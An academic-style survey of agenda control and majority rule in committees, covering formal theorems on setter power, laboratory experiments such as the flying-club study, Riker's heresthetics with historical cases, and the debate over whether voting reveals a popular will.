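Ali and colleagues prove that *w* is the only equilibrium outcome in this example with at least three rounds, whatever the default. They assume that voters act as if their own vote could decide each result.

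### When the setter can always find an improvement

The example works because, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call such a decision manipulable. They prove that, with a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, the setter obtains the favourite policy from every default if and only if the decision is manipulable, provided there are enough rounds. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

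A small change in preferences can break the chain. Suppose majorities now prefer *x* to *w* and *z*, *w* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *w*. From *z*, the setter can reach *x* but never *w*, however many rounds there are. The setter would now do better with a fixed agenda. If the setter committed to proposing *w* first and *y* second, voters would accept *w* because rejecting it would lead to *y*. Without a binding agenda, voters know that the setter would rather propose *x* than *y* in the second round, so they reject *w*.

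A Condorcet winner has the same effect. No policy beats it, so the setter cannot move the group away from it, and the decision is manipulable only if the Condorcet winner is the setter's favourite. Manipulability is therefore far from guaranteed when the list of options is short and fixed.

By contrast, it almost always holds in a policy space with at least three dimensions. Ali and colleagues prove this for voters who care only about how far a policy is from their ideal point. In three dimensions, it holds whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie on one plane.

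From any policy other than the setter's ideal point, a small move at right angles to the line joining the two barely changes the distance to that ideal point. In three dimensions, these sideways moves form a plane, and the policy could survive every challenge on that plane only if the voters balanced in the way Plott's condition requires. If no four ideal points share a plane, the voters don't balance, so a majority prefers some small sideways move to the current policy. The setter can then tilt this move very slightly towards their own ideal point, so that both they and the majority gain.

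In two dimensions, the sideways moves lie along a single line, and a policy at the median of that line beats every other policy on it, so the argument can fail. Ali and colleagues show that it always fails when the setter's ideal point lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideal points, as it does for a budget chair who wants (4, 3). In one dimension, the setter can't improve on any policy between their own ideal point and the median voter's.

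The chair could respond by adding a third issue, such as library opening hours, and insisting on proposals that cover all three. This can work even if the library's hours are already what the chair wants, as long as the four ideal points no longer lie on one plane.

The theorem holds even if the voters largely agree and the setter wants something far from all their views. This is consistent with the limits set by the yolk, because the theorem guarantees success only if there are enough rounds. Each extra round changes the final outcome to one that a majority prefers, so it can move that outcome outwards by at most the yolk's diameter. The yolk is small when voters largely agree, so a setter with distant aims may need more rounds than any meeting could hold.

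This difficulty disappears if proposals can redistribute money freely, because the setter can then take some from one voter and share it among all the others. Suppose there are *n* voters and a proposal needs *q* votes to pass. In each round the setter can do without the support of *n* − *q* voters, and Ali and colleagues prove that *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, are enough to obtain the setter's favourite policy. Three rounds are enough if a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes. In a group of nine that requires eight votes, the setter may need nine rounds. The result does not apply if any voter has a veto.

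These theorems assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences and that the voters correctly predict every later proposal. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters have limited foresight, when a committee controls the agenda instead of one person, or when voters form blocs. Blocs could matter a good deal. In the four-policy example, if the three voters could bind themselves to reject every proposal, they would keep *z*, which they all prefer to *w*.

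### Why deadlines help the setter

In the three-round example, everyone knows that the last proposal is final. Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) studied what happens if a setter can reopen the decision without limit. Ali and colleagues apply Anesi and Seidmann's model to the four policies. In this model, the process ends only when the setter proposes the existing default or voters reject a proposal.

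Voters know that if the group adopts *x*, the setter will then propose *w*, which beats *x*. If the default is *y*, they refuse to move to *x* or *w*, because both lead to *w* and a majority prefers *y* to *w*. If the default is *z*, the setter can obtain only *y*.

A deadline helps the setter by letting them promise to stop. If *y* is the default and there is only one round, voters can safely accept an offer of *x*, but without a deadline the same offer fails and the group keeps *y*. Ali and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of options, extra rounds before a known deadline never hurt the setter, while an open-ended process never gives the setter more than a single round would.

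The setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or by attaching the decision to another that can't wait, such as raising a government's debt limit. In decisions with transfers under majority rule, the setter prevails even if voters learn of the deadline only three rounds in advance. A chair who controls both the proposals and the closing date has more power than one who controls only the proposals.

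### Does immunity to agenda control have a price?

A group that tries to protect itself by deciding only matters on which the order of votes makes no difference leaves itself open to another kind of influence, as Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out*. In their model, a committee chooses a policy in each of many periods and learns about a policy by trying it. They call the process agenda-independent if changing the structure or order of the votes cannot change what the committee chooses. With strategic voters and majority rule, agenda-independence requires a Condorcet winner at every stage of the committee's learning.

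They illustrate the argument with a three-period example. Left alone, a committee would choose policy B, then A, then A again. If an interest group that wants A forced it through in the first period, this could backfire, because the committee would enter the second period having tried A instead of B, and might turn to policy C and never come back to A.

But this can't happen if the process is agenda-independent. B must have been the Condorcet winner at the start. Trying A has not changed how members compare B with C, so only A or B can win in the second period. If A wins, the group already has two periods of its policy. If B wins, the committee has tried A and B once each, just as it would have without interference, and it chooses A in the third period. Either way, the group gets A at least as often as it would have without interference.

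Anesi and Yu extend this to cases where nobody can predict what the committee will learn. Under agenda-independence, a group that makes its policy more likely in some periods never reduces how often the committee is expected to adopt it overall. Without agenda-independence, intervention may backfire. In one of their examples, the committee would have adopted the group's policy in every period from the second onwards, but it abandons the policy for good because the group forces it through in the first.

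They conclude that every process in their model is open to manipulation by agenda setters or by special interests. The claim about special interests means only that outside pressure, once it succeeds, will not backfire. It leaves open whether any group has the money or access to succeed. Their agenda-independence is also narrower than outcome-neutrality. Every agenda in the model includes every policy, so a process can pass their test even though a chair could change the result by leaving an option off the list.

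### How much power each set of rules gives the setter

The table compares the rules using the four-policy example, where *z* is the default and *w* is the setter's favourite. The distances apply to policies in a space. In them, *d* is the default's distance from the centre of the yolk, *r* is the yolk's radius, and *k* is the number of votes.

| Voters and rules | What the setter can obtain | Furthest from the centre | Result from *z* |
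|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, or the default voted on last | The best policy for the setter that beats the default | *d* + 2*r* | *y* |
| Sincere voters, free choice of proposals | Any policy that a chain of majority votes connects to the default | *d* + 2*kr* | *w* |
| Strategic voters, amendment agenda fixed in advance | The best policy for the setter that the default does not cover | *d* + 4*r* | *x* |
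| Strategic voters, successive agenda fixed in advance | Any policy that a chain of majority votes connects to the default | *d* + 2*kr* | *w* |
| Strategic voters, real-time control, known deadline | The setter's favourite, if the decision is manipulable and there are enough rounds | *d* + 2*kr* | *w* |
| Strategic voters, real-time control, no deadline | Nothing better than with a single proposal | *d* + 2*r* | *y* |
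| Strategic voters, amendment procedure, any member may add options | No special power; a Condorcet winner wins if there is one | 4*r* | *x*, *y* or *z* |
| One issue at a time, free proposals on each | Influence through how the setter defines the issues | Depends on the issues | Not applicable; (1, 0) or (1, 1) in the budget example |

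## What happened when researchers set the agenda for real groups?

Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft its members could use. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) recall that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still had strong and conflicting opinions about the remaining options. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and could shape the agenda.

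### A flying club chooses its fleet

In *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), Levine and Plott describe designing an agenda to lead a flying club of about 65 members to the fleet that the two of them preferred. Members would answer questions about features of the fleet, such as the number and types of planes, instead of voting on whole fleets. Each answer would rule out every fleet that did not fit it.

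Breaking the decision into parts was reasonable, because even the amendment procedure would need 299 votes to get through 300 possible fleets. But a member who votes on one feature has to guess how the votes on the others will turn out. Someone who wants a seventh plane only if it is large cannot express that in a vote on the number of planes alone.

The club voted 14 to 6 for seven planes and split 10 to 10 on the second type of plane. The chairman tried and failed three times to change the agenda, and so had less control over the questions than the people who had written them. The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott had designed the agenda to produce, although a different fleet was the Condorcet winner.

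Under the amendment procedure, where members vote between single options, sincere voters would have chosen that other fleet whatever the order of votes. When members vote between groups of options instead, a fleet that could beat every rival one-on-one may lose early because unpopular fleets share its group.

*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) is the working paper that became both articles. In it, Levine and Plott claimed that the way options are grouped is a major influence on what a group chooses, that this influence is regular enough to model, and that the discovery has important practical implications. One meeting could not establish all that. Nobody could rerun it with the same members and a different agenda. Only 20 people voted on each of the two questions, and one vote was tied, so a single member's absence could have changed the answer. Levine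 and Plott could not control what members wanted or what they said to one another, and they had a stake in the result. A sceptic could reasonably suppose that the club would have chosen the same fleet anyway, or that Levine and Plott had been lucky.

### Predicting votes between groups of options

In a vote between two single options, a sincere member backs the one they prefer. When each side contains several options, it is less obvious what sincere voting means. Plott and Levine considered three rules a member might follow: back the side that contains their favourite option, vote against the side that contains their least favourite, or back the side whose options they value more on average.

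The rules can conflict. For example, a member might receive $8 if the group chooses A, $1 for B, $6 for C, $5 for D and $4 for E, with the first vote between {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The first rule favours {A, B}, because it contains A. The second favours {C, D, E}, because it excludes B. The third also favours {C, D, E}, because its average value is $5, compared with $4.50 for {A, B}.

Plott and Levine gave each rule a probability rather than trying to work out which rule a particular person would follow, so their model predicts how likely a vote is to go one way or the other. In an invented example with 21 members, eight favour {A, B} under all three rules and six favour {C, D, E} under all three. The other seven have the payoffs above, and each has an even chance of following the first rule. {A, B} needs 11 votes, so it wins if at least three of those seven support it, which has a probability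 of 99/128, or about 77 percent.

The setter can improve these odds by regrouping the options. If the first vote is between {A, C} and {B, D, E}, the 7 members would vote for {A, C} under all three rules, since it contains their two best options and not their worst. If the other 14 members divide as before, {A, C} wins by 15 votes to 6. A setter who wants A therefore looks for groupings in which most members would vote for the set containing A whichever rule they use.

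A natural measure of an agenda's strength is the chance that the side containing the setter's target wins every vote. If that side has a 77 percent chance of winning the first vote and a 90 percent chance of winning the second, and the votes are independent, the agenda succeeds about 70 percent of the time. None of the three rules requires members to predict how others will vote later, so the model describes people who do not look ahead.

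### Four agendas and a straw vote

Plott and Levine tested the idea on groups of 21 people. They offered each person a fixed sum for each of five alternatives, paid if the group chose it. They therefore knew what everyone wanted, which they could not know at the flying club. They could also change the agenda while preferences stayed the same. They wrote four agendas, each designed to produce a particular result.

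Three of the four groups chose the alternative that Plott and Levine had planned. If each group had picked one of the five alternatives at random, the chance of at least three choosing the planned one would have been less than 3 percent. Random choice is a weak comparison, since some alternatives may have been popular under any agenda. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the flying club's decision to luck.

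In the fourth group, a straw vote revealed members' preferences, and the group went on to choose a different alternative. One reading is that agenda control depends on members not knowing each other's preferences. Once they can see how much support each alternative has, they can tell which outcome the agenda is leading to and vote to prevent it. On this reading, any group could easily defend itself by holding a straw vote before its first binding vote.

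On the other reading, the fourth group did not really test the agenda, because a setter who allows the extra step of a straw vote gives up part of the control that the setter has in the model. A manipulator would therefore need to prevent straw votes. Similarly, the flying club's agenda survived only because the chairman failed to change it.

The two readings agree on what happened but differ on what counts as the agenda. A single group is not enough to show how reliable the defence is. Because the model predicts only probabilities, one failure in four might also have occurred without the straw vote. Plott and Levine concluded that the agenda can influence a committee's decision "within a range of circumstances", but they did not know the limits of that range and thought their account of how the agenda influences decisions needed improvement.

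### How quickly do people learn to look ahead?

Members may respond to a straw vote by voting strategically, so the setter needs to know whether they will. In the three-member assembly on animals, a chair who wants F (always weigh animals' interests) can get it by putting N (silence about animals) against L first, but only if members vote sincerely. If they vote strategically, the chair should put L against F first. Members who foresee that L would lose to N in the last vote, and that F would beat N, treat the first vote as a choice between N and F, and F wins. But if the chair is wrong and members vote sincerely, the same order produces N.

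Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees that followed a fixed sequence of two-way votes. They observed that an agenda setter who knows whether members vote sincerely or strategically can control the final decision. Members voted sincerely at first, but strategic voting became more common with experience. It was more likely to develop when members kept the same preferences from one meeting to the next than when the experimenters announced how many voters had each set of preferences.

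That finding weakens the first reading of the straw vote. Knowing what others want is necessary for strategic voting, but Eckel and Holt's committees learned more from going through the same decision repeatedly. A club that meets once to buy aircraft gets no such practice, and neither does an assembly that votes once on each question. (A straw vote may also work in other ways, for example by showing supporters of a popular option that they should stick together.)

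*Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also reports evidence against the view that people generally vote strategically, even with a simplified agenda. Other experiments suggest that people do look ahead when they can easily see what they would lose by not doing so. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson (1991) charged every member of a committee a fixed amount each time a proposal passed. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014), a survey of laboratory research, explains that members might then vote against a proposal that would benefit them, for fear it would lead to further costly changes. Some committees never left the bad policy they started with. Palfrey takes this as a sign that members anticipated later votes.

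Members who know the order of votes can trade support as well as vote strategically. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* describes an experiment in which committees voted on a series of separate yes-or-no proposals, all known in advance. If members are rational and care only about their own payoffs, a chair should gain nothing from choosing the order of such proposals. In the experiment, however, members traded votes, and early proposals benefited. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and other members did little to punish them because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

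### Splitting a committee of ten

In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) had a committee of ten choose one of fifteen options. A designer divided the members into two subcommittees and gave each some of the options. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority rule, and the full committee then voted between the two winners. The designer had no power over the list of options or the order in which members proposed them.

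The participants were Caltech students, who earned money according to which option won. They could not discuss the decision, and each knew only their own payoffs. Every round used the same ten preference rankings, but the researchers changed which person had which ranking. Option A was the Condorcet winner among all ten, so a single committee working through the whole list would have tended to choose it.

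To get B chosen instead, the designer assigned A to a subcommittee where a majority preferred G. The other subcommittee had five members who would choose B from their options. If both subcommittees voted as expected, A would be eliminated and the full committee would choose between B and G, with a majority of the ten members preferring B.

Plott and Merlob divided the same ten rankings in different ways to aim for B, C, F, H and K. The full committee chose the target in 27 of 30 trials, compared with about two expected from random choice among fifteen options. All three failures began when a subcommittee made a choice the designer hadn't expected. In one, a subcommittee chose A instead of the expected D, and A then won in the full committee.

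The method was much less reliable when each subcommittee had a chair and only the chair could second a proposal. The target won 10 times out of 30. Plott and Merlob had expected only about 12 wins, because the chair's power to block proposals often made several results stable, including ones the designer did not want.

Plott and Merlob found that members mostly proposed and voted without looking ahead, despite fifteen rounds of practice. This fits Eckel and Holt's finding about experience, since people who receive new preferences have less opportunity to learn how a particular decision will unfold. It also limits how far the result generalizes. Plott and Merlob suggest that keeping members uninformed may be essential to this kind of manipulation, and they did not test what would happen if members knew the designer's aim.

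In this experiment, every option was on the list, every vote followed majority rule, and all ten members took part in the final choice. Yet five different options won, depending on how the designer divided the work. The design was therefore far from outcome-neutral, even though there was a Condorcet winner and nobody controlled the order of proposals within a subcommittee.

### What committees choose when anyone can propose

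To judge how much an agenda setter changes the outcome, we need to know what the group would have done without one. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about the U.S. Congress. If a law suits the majority party, the party's leaders may have used the agenda to pass it, or the party may simply have had enough votes. McKelvey's theorem is little help here because it does not predict which outcome a group will settle on.

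In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott examined what happens when anybody can make proposals. They ran 65 committees of five people. The policies were points on a blackboard, and each member's payment depended on the point the committee chose. Every committee started from a point that paid all its members badly. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority supported it. The meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

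In 50 of the committees, the members' preferences left one policy that no other could defeat. For the other 15, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point a short distance, so that every policy could lose to another. If cycles made committees unpredictable, this small change should have made their decisions vary widely.

When there was an unbeaten policy, few committees chose it exactly (3 of 10 in one series and 7 of 40 in another), but the results clustered around it. Of the sixteen theories that Fiorina and Plott compared, the one that predicted this policy did best. When there was no unbeaten policy, the results still clustered in much the same way, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered and used". Results varied more when the payments were small, which is a reason for caution about experiments in which participants have little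 at stake.

These committees' results don't contradict McKelvey, since no one controlled their agenda. But the experiment does challenge the expectation that a group without an unbeaten policy will wander over the whole space if left to itself. Palfrey reports that Plott later found similar clustering in committees of 23 to 45 people, and that clustering persisted when Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook limited each proposal to a single issue.

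Giving one member control over proposals, however, had a clear effect. Roger Kormendi and Plott (1982) used one of the arrangements with an unbeaten policy, but let one of the five members, the gatekeeper, block any proposal. In theory, every policy on the line between the unbeaten policy and the gatekeeper's ideal point is then stable. From any point on this line, a move closer to the gatekeeper's ideal point takes the policy further from that of the central member, with whom majorities agree, so no proposal can satisfy both the gatekeeper and a majority. Kormendi and Plott tried two gatekeepers, and Palfrey notes that the results closely matched the prediction for each.

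### Does the uncovered set predict the results?

The uncovered set, a candidate for Fiorina and Plott's missing theory, appeared soon afterwards. It limits what an agenda setter can get from strategic voters with a fixed amendment agenda, but it was hard to compute for most groups. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, estimated it by computer and compared it with the results of earlier experiments.

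Their method replaces the continuous policy space with a grid of points, and a computer removes every point that another point covers. The remaining points approximate the uncovered set, and a finer grid gives a closer approximation. When Bianco and colleagues applied the method to the 15 Fiorina and Plott committees that had no unbeaten policy, 12 of the results fell inside the uncovered set and one fell very close to its edge.

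For *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008), Bianco, Lynch and colleagues then ran their own experiments. Some groups had 5 members, who could exchange anonymous messages by computer. Others had 35 members, who used paper and could communicate little or not at all. Voting began at a policy outside the Pareto set, meaning that at least one other policy was better for everyone. A randomly chosen member made each proposal, and a majority could end the session after any vote. The experiments used two arrangements of ideal points for each group size, each with the uncovered set in a different place.

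| Group | Sessions | Results in the uncovered set | Results in it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncovered set made up about 64 percent of the Pareto set in that arrangement. The second row is stronger evidence, because the uncovered set contained 61 percent of the results while making up only 18 percent of the Pareto set. In the larger groups, fewer than half the results fell strictly inside the uncovered set, and the theory does well only if near misses count. Results did move when the uncovered set moved, and a theory that simply predicted the middle of the space would also need to explain that.

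Palfrey accepts that the uncovered set fits many experiments, but objects that it is often too large to give precise predictions. When there is an unbeaten policy, the uncovered set contains only that policy, yet committees often choose a different one. How often they do so also depends on how much money is at stake, even if every member's ranking of the policies stays the same, which a theory based only on rankings can't explain.

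In theory, the uncovered set constrains groups because their members look ahead, but Eckel and Holt found that inexperienced members mostly do not. Committees may therefore end up in the uncovered set for some other reason, perhaps fairness, since policies near the centre of opinion tend to give everybody something.

Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller separated the two explanations in 1984, using committees in which the unbeaten option differed from the fair one. According to Palfrey, their three-person committees chose the fair option 8 times out of 10. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein offered another explanation in 1990. If people ignore small differences in payoff, a majority may not replace the fair option with one that is only slightly better for them. Using a threshold estimated from their own experiment, they found that both the fair and the unbeaten options in Eavey and Miller's study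 were stable.

Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, tested the role of fairness more directly by varying how fairly the available policies divided the benefits while keeping the uncovered set fixed. A theory based on the uncovered set alone predicts that committees' choices would not change. Sauermann found strong evidence that members' concern for others affected those choices.

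Experiments with repeated decisions weaken the case that committees reliably settle on one policy. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly. The results moved away from the unbeaten policy as the experiment went on. In another experiment, with 20 rounds, Sauermann (2020) found that committees without an unbeaten policy were no less stable than those with one. Greater conflict between members' preferences did make decisions less stable. The clustering of results in one-off committees is therefore good evidence against chaos, but weaker evidence that a group has one natural answer that an agenda setter diverts it from.

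### Undisclosed and accidental influence

In a footnote to their flying-club study, Levine and Plott discussed the ethical problem of using a position of trust to influence a group without telling its members. The other members could see the questions and vote freely on them, but they did not know that the questions had been chosen to produce a particular fleet. Knowing this might have given them a reason to support the chairman, who tried three times to change the agenda.

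Members' satisfaction is a poor safeguard here. Plott and Merlob report that participants in their experiment thought the procedure fair, although it was designed to replace the group's Condorcet winner with an option the designer wanted. The researchers had made perceived fairness a goal of the design, and they acknowledged that members might reject the procedure if they understood its purpose.

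Levine and Plott also pointed out that an agenda can affect a decision by accident. If a club secretary with no opinion about aircraft happened to write the same questions they did, and members voted the same way, the club would buy the same fleet. Disclosure would have exposed Levine and Plott's plan, but the secretary would have none to disclose.

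## How can raising a new issue overturn a settled majority?

In the experiments, researchers kept members' preferences and the options fixed and changed only the agenda. A politician who expects to lose can also raise a new issue that divides the majority about to win. William Riker made this tactic central to what he called heresthetics, the art of winning by restructuring the choice people face instead of persuading them.

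### How heresthetics differs from rhetoric

Riker (1991) described both rhetoric and heresthetics as techniques of winning. Rhetoric works by persuasion, whereas in heresthetics "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". A member who wants stricter rules for AI uses rhetoric when she argues that AI is more dangerous than her colleagues think. She uses heresthetics when she ties the stricter rules to something they already want, without trying to change their opinions.

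Riker identified three devices. The first is agenda control, which Levine and Plott used at the flying club. The second is strategic voting, in which Riker included trading votes across issues. In the third, a politician introduces a new dimension, so that people who agreed on the old issue disagree once the new one also counts.

New dimensions are often introduced in speeches, which makes them hard to tell apart from rhetoric. Policy & Politics' *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) argues that policymakers can rescue an unpopular policy by framing it to tap attitudes people already hold. Listeners only need to start judging the policy by a different one of their existing opinions.

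### From one issue to two

Suppose Hana, Ivan and Jo must decide how cautious an AI system should be, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. Hana wants 1, Ivan wants 2 and Jo wants 3. They settle on 2, which beats every other level in a two-way vote.

Somebody then proposes also deciding how much weight the system should give to animals. Hana wants a weight of 2, Ivan wants 0 and Jo wants 1. Their ideal points, written as (caution, animals), are now (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1). If they vote on each issue separately, the median position wins on each, and the result is (2, 1). No majority wants to change either number alone. This is a structure-induced equilibrium, like the one the budget committee reached by voting on parks and roads separately.

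Once a single proposal can change both numbers, a majority may overturn the result. The table shows how far each member's ideal point is from three possible policies.

| Policy | Hana (1, 2) | Ivan (2, 0) | Jo (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2.1, 1.2) | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| (2.5, 1) | 1.80 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

Hana and Jo both prefer (2.1, 1.2) to (2, 1), so it wins by two votes to one. Hana accepts slightly more caution than she would like in return for more weight on animals, and Jo makes the opposite trade.

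Ivan and Jo would then vote to replace (2.1, 1.2) with (2.5, 1). But Hana and Ivan prefer (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), which completes a majority cycle. A chair who wanted more caution could hold the first two votes and then close the meeting. If members voted sincerely, caution would rise from 2 to 2.5 and the weight on animals would return to 1, even though nobody had changed their mind about caution.

Any second issue could have the same effect as animals if it divided the members differently from the first. If Hana, Ivan and Jo instead wanted animal weights of 2, 1 and 0, their ideal points would lie on a straight line with Ivan's in the middle, and (2, 1) would beat every other policy. Adding animals to an agenda therefore unsettles a majority only if animals divide the members differently from the original issue and someone can propose changes to both at once.

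The example also doesn't show that the members should have left animals out. If they had voted only on caution, with a default weight of 0 on animals, the policy would have been (2, 0). Ivan wants exactly that policy, but Hana and Jo both prefer (2, 1).

### Pliny and the freedmen

Riker supported his theory with historical cases, which the political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined in *Democracy Defended* (2003). One of the oldest comes from a letter by Pliny the Younger about a meeting of the Roman Senate in AD 105. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or had killed him on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). In Roman Letters' translation, *To Ariston*, Pliny proposed acquitting them, a second senator proposed banishing them to an island, and a third proposed executing them.

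The supporters of banishment and death sat together, ready to defeat acquittal first and decide the penalty afterwards. Pliny insisted that the Senate count the three groups separately. He argued that people who agreed only in rejecting acquittal did not have a common proposal. But the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment, and his followers went with him.

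In *Pliny, Epistles 8.14* (2010), the classicist Christopher Whitton explains the manoeuvre with an invented example in which 45 percent of senators favour acquittal, 25 percent banishment and 30 percent death. Acquittal would win a three-way count, but once the supporters of death switch to banishment, banishment wins by 55 to 45.

With those figures, banishment is also the Condorcet winner. It beats acquittal by 55 to 45, and it beats death by 70 to 30 if the senators who favour acquittal prefer banishment to death. It would also have won under the procedure Pliny opposed. His change to the agenda would have produced a different result only if the senators had voted sincerely, but some voted strategically.

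Pliny's letter is good evidence that Romans understood agenda control, but it doesn't reliably show that the tactic worked. Pliny doesn't say outright which proposal won. Whitton infers from the order in which Pliny lists the proposals that banishment won, but according to a conference abstract, *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, Pliny secured acquittal. The English translation gives acquittal more supporters than the other two proposals combined, in which case it would have won under either procedure without any manipulation.

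### Choosing the American president

*The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) gives a more detailed case from the convention that wrote the U.S. Constitution in 1787. Each state delegation had one vote. The delegates repeatedly decided that the national legislature should choose the president, and on 24 July they chose this over a system of electors by seven states to four. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania kept looking for an alternative because they wanted a president who did not depend on the legislature.

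Supporters of electors got their chance from an opponent, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who wanted the legislature to choose the president. On 24 August he moved that its two houses vote in a joint ballot. The small states had recently won equal representation in the Senate, and a joint ballot would weaken it because members of the other house would outnumber the senators. Rutledge's motion passed seven to four, but it turned a question about choosing presidents into one about the power of large and small states. Morris then moved for electors again, and this time the vote was tied.

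| Comparison | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election by the legislature against electors | 24 July | Legislature, 7–4 |
| Joint ballot against the houses voting separately | 24 August | Joint ballot, 7–4 |
| Electors against the joint ballot | 24 August | Tie, 4–4, with two delegations divided |

The convention passed the deadlocked issue to a committee, which devised the electoral college. The delegates approved it by nine states to two. Riker thought election by the legislature would probably have survived if Rutledge had not raised the joint ballot. If so, a member of the winning side introduced the new dimension by mistake, and the losers took advantage of it.

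The evidence for a cycle is weak. One of the three comparisons was a tie, and the votes took place a month apart. In between, one Virginia delegate went home and another apparently changed sides. Several delegations were so evenly split that one absence could change their vote, and Riker had to guess who had left the room. He also inferred Morris's leading role in the committee from Morris's conduct elsewhere.

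A less sinister explanation is that the delegates may simply have preferred the committee's plan to everything they had considered before. It offered something to almost everyone. Electors would meet in their own states, which saved distant delegations the cost of travel, and small states received more electors than their populations alone would have justified. Even so, the case shows why a model with a fixed list of options can miss much of politics, since the winning option did not exist when the debate began.

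### Slavery and school aid

Riker's best-known example of a new dimension is slavery. In his account, the Democrats had long won national elections by uniting northern and southern voters on economic questions, until their opponents split this coalition by making slavery the main issue. Abraham Lincoln helped split it in 1858, when he was running for the Senate in Illinois against the Democrat Stephen Douglas. At a debate in Freeport, he asked Douglas whether settlers could lawfully exclude slavery from a territory before it became a state. If Douglas said no, he would lose support in Illinois, and if he said yes, he would offend the South. Douglas said yes and kept his Senate seat. Two years later, southern Democrats ran their own candidate for president against him, and Lincoln won.

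The order of events weakens the story. Douglas had already given the same answer in public before Freeport, and southern leaders had already turned against him for opposing a pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. Slavery had also divided Congress for decades, so Lincoln could not have introduced it as a new issue. At most, Lincoln's question made an existing division harder for Douglas to hide.

Riker also argued that voters' preferences in the 1860 election formed a majority cycle. Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the popular vote against three opponents, and Riker estimated how each candidate's supporters would have ranked the others. Mackie disputed these estimates and concluded that Douglas would have beaten each rival in a two-way vote. Nobody recorded voters' second choices, so both conclusions depend on estimates. If Mackie is right, Lincoln won because of the electoral system,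 not because of a cycle.

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment denying the money to segregated schools. The House adopted it by 225 votes to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. Riker believed that many Republicans who opposed any federal aid had voted for the amendment to kill the bill, because they knew that southern Democrats would not support it once amended. On this view, the majority preferences formed a cycle: the amended bill beat the original, no bill beat the amended bill, and the original would have beaten no bill.

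The House never voted on that last comparison. Mackie argued that the original bill would have failed as well, in which case there was no cycle and the amendment did not change the outcome.

Supporters of a bill can save it by voting against an amendment they like, so in theory "killer amendments" such as Powell's should always fail. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) examines why some succeed and what political constraints stop legislators from voting strategically. A northern Democrat who opposed Powell's amendment in 1956, for example, would have had to explain to voters why he had voted to let federal money go to segregated schools.

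### Does a vote express the will of the people?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used cycles and manipulation to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that voting reveals what the people want and that what they want should become policy. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes his verdict that populism fails "merely because it is empty". If there is no popular will for a vote to reveal, nobody can be obliged to follow it.

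Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, separates two arguments for this conclusion. The first starts from Arrow's theorem and holds that different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, with no neutral test to identify the correct one, so the rule helps determine the result as much as the voters do. Riker's second argument applies even if a society chooses one good rule and treats its results as the popular will, as a populist might propose. Any rule can be manipulated through the agenda or strategic voting, and an observer who sees only the result cannot tell whether this happened. When Riker called results arbitrary or meaningless, he meant that nobody could safely infer voters' real preferences from them, not that they were random.

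Riker still defended democracy, but on the more modest ground that elections let voters remove bad officials. Ingham thinks this gets the implications backwards. He imagines a country where only members of a privileged class run for office and all of them want the same unpopular policies. Voters there can remove any official but can't control policy. In an assembly that decides policy directly, any majority can block a proposal, whether or not a popular will exists. Ingham's argument suits a citizens' assembly well, but members can block only the proposals that whoever sets the agenda puts to a vote.

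In reply to Riker, Mackie (2009) accepts in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that manipulation might go undetected in any single vote, but argues that it does not follow that it could go undetected in all votes taken together. Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* similarly accuses Riker of treating a hypothetical possibility as a fact. Riker also said that nobody could work out what voters really wanted, yet he had to do so to show that Powell's opponents or Lincoln had manipulated a result.

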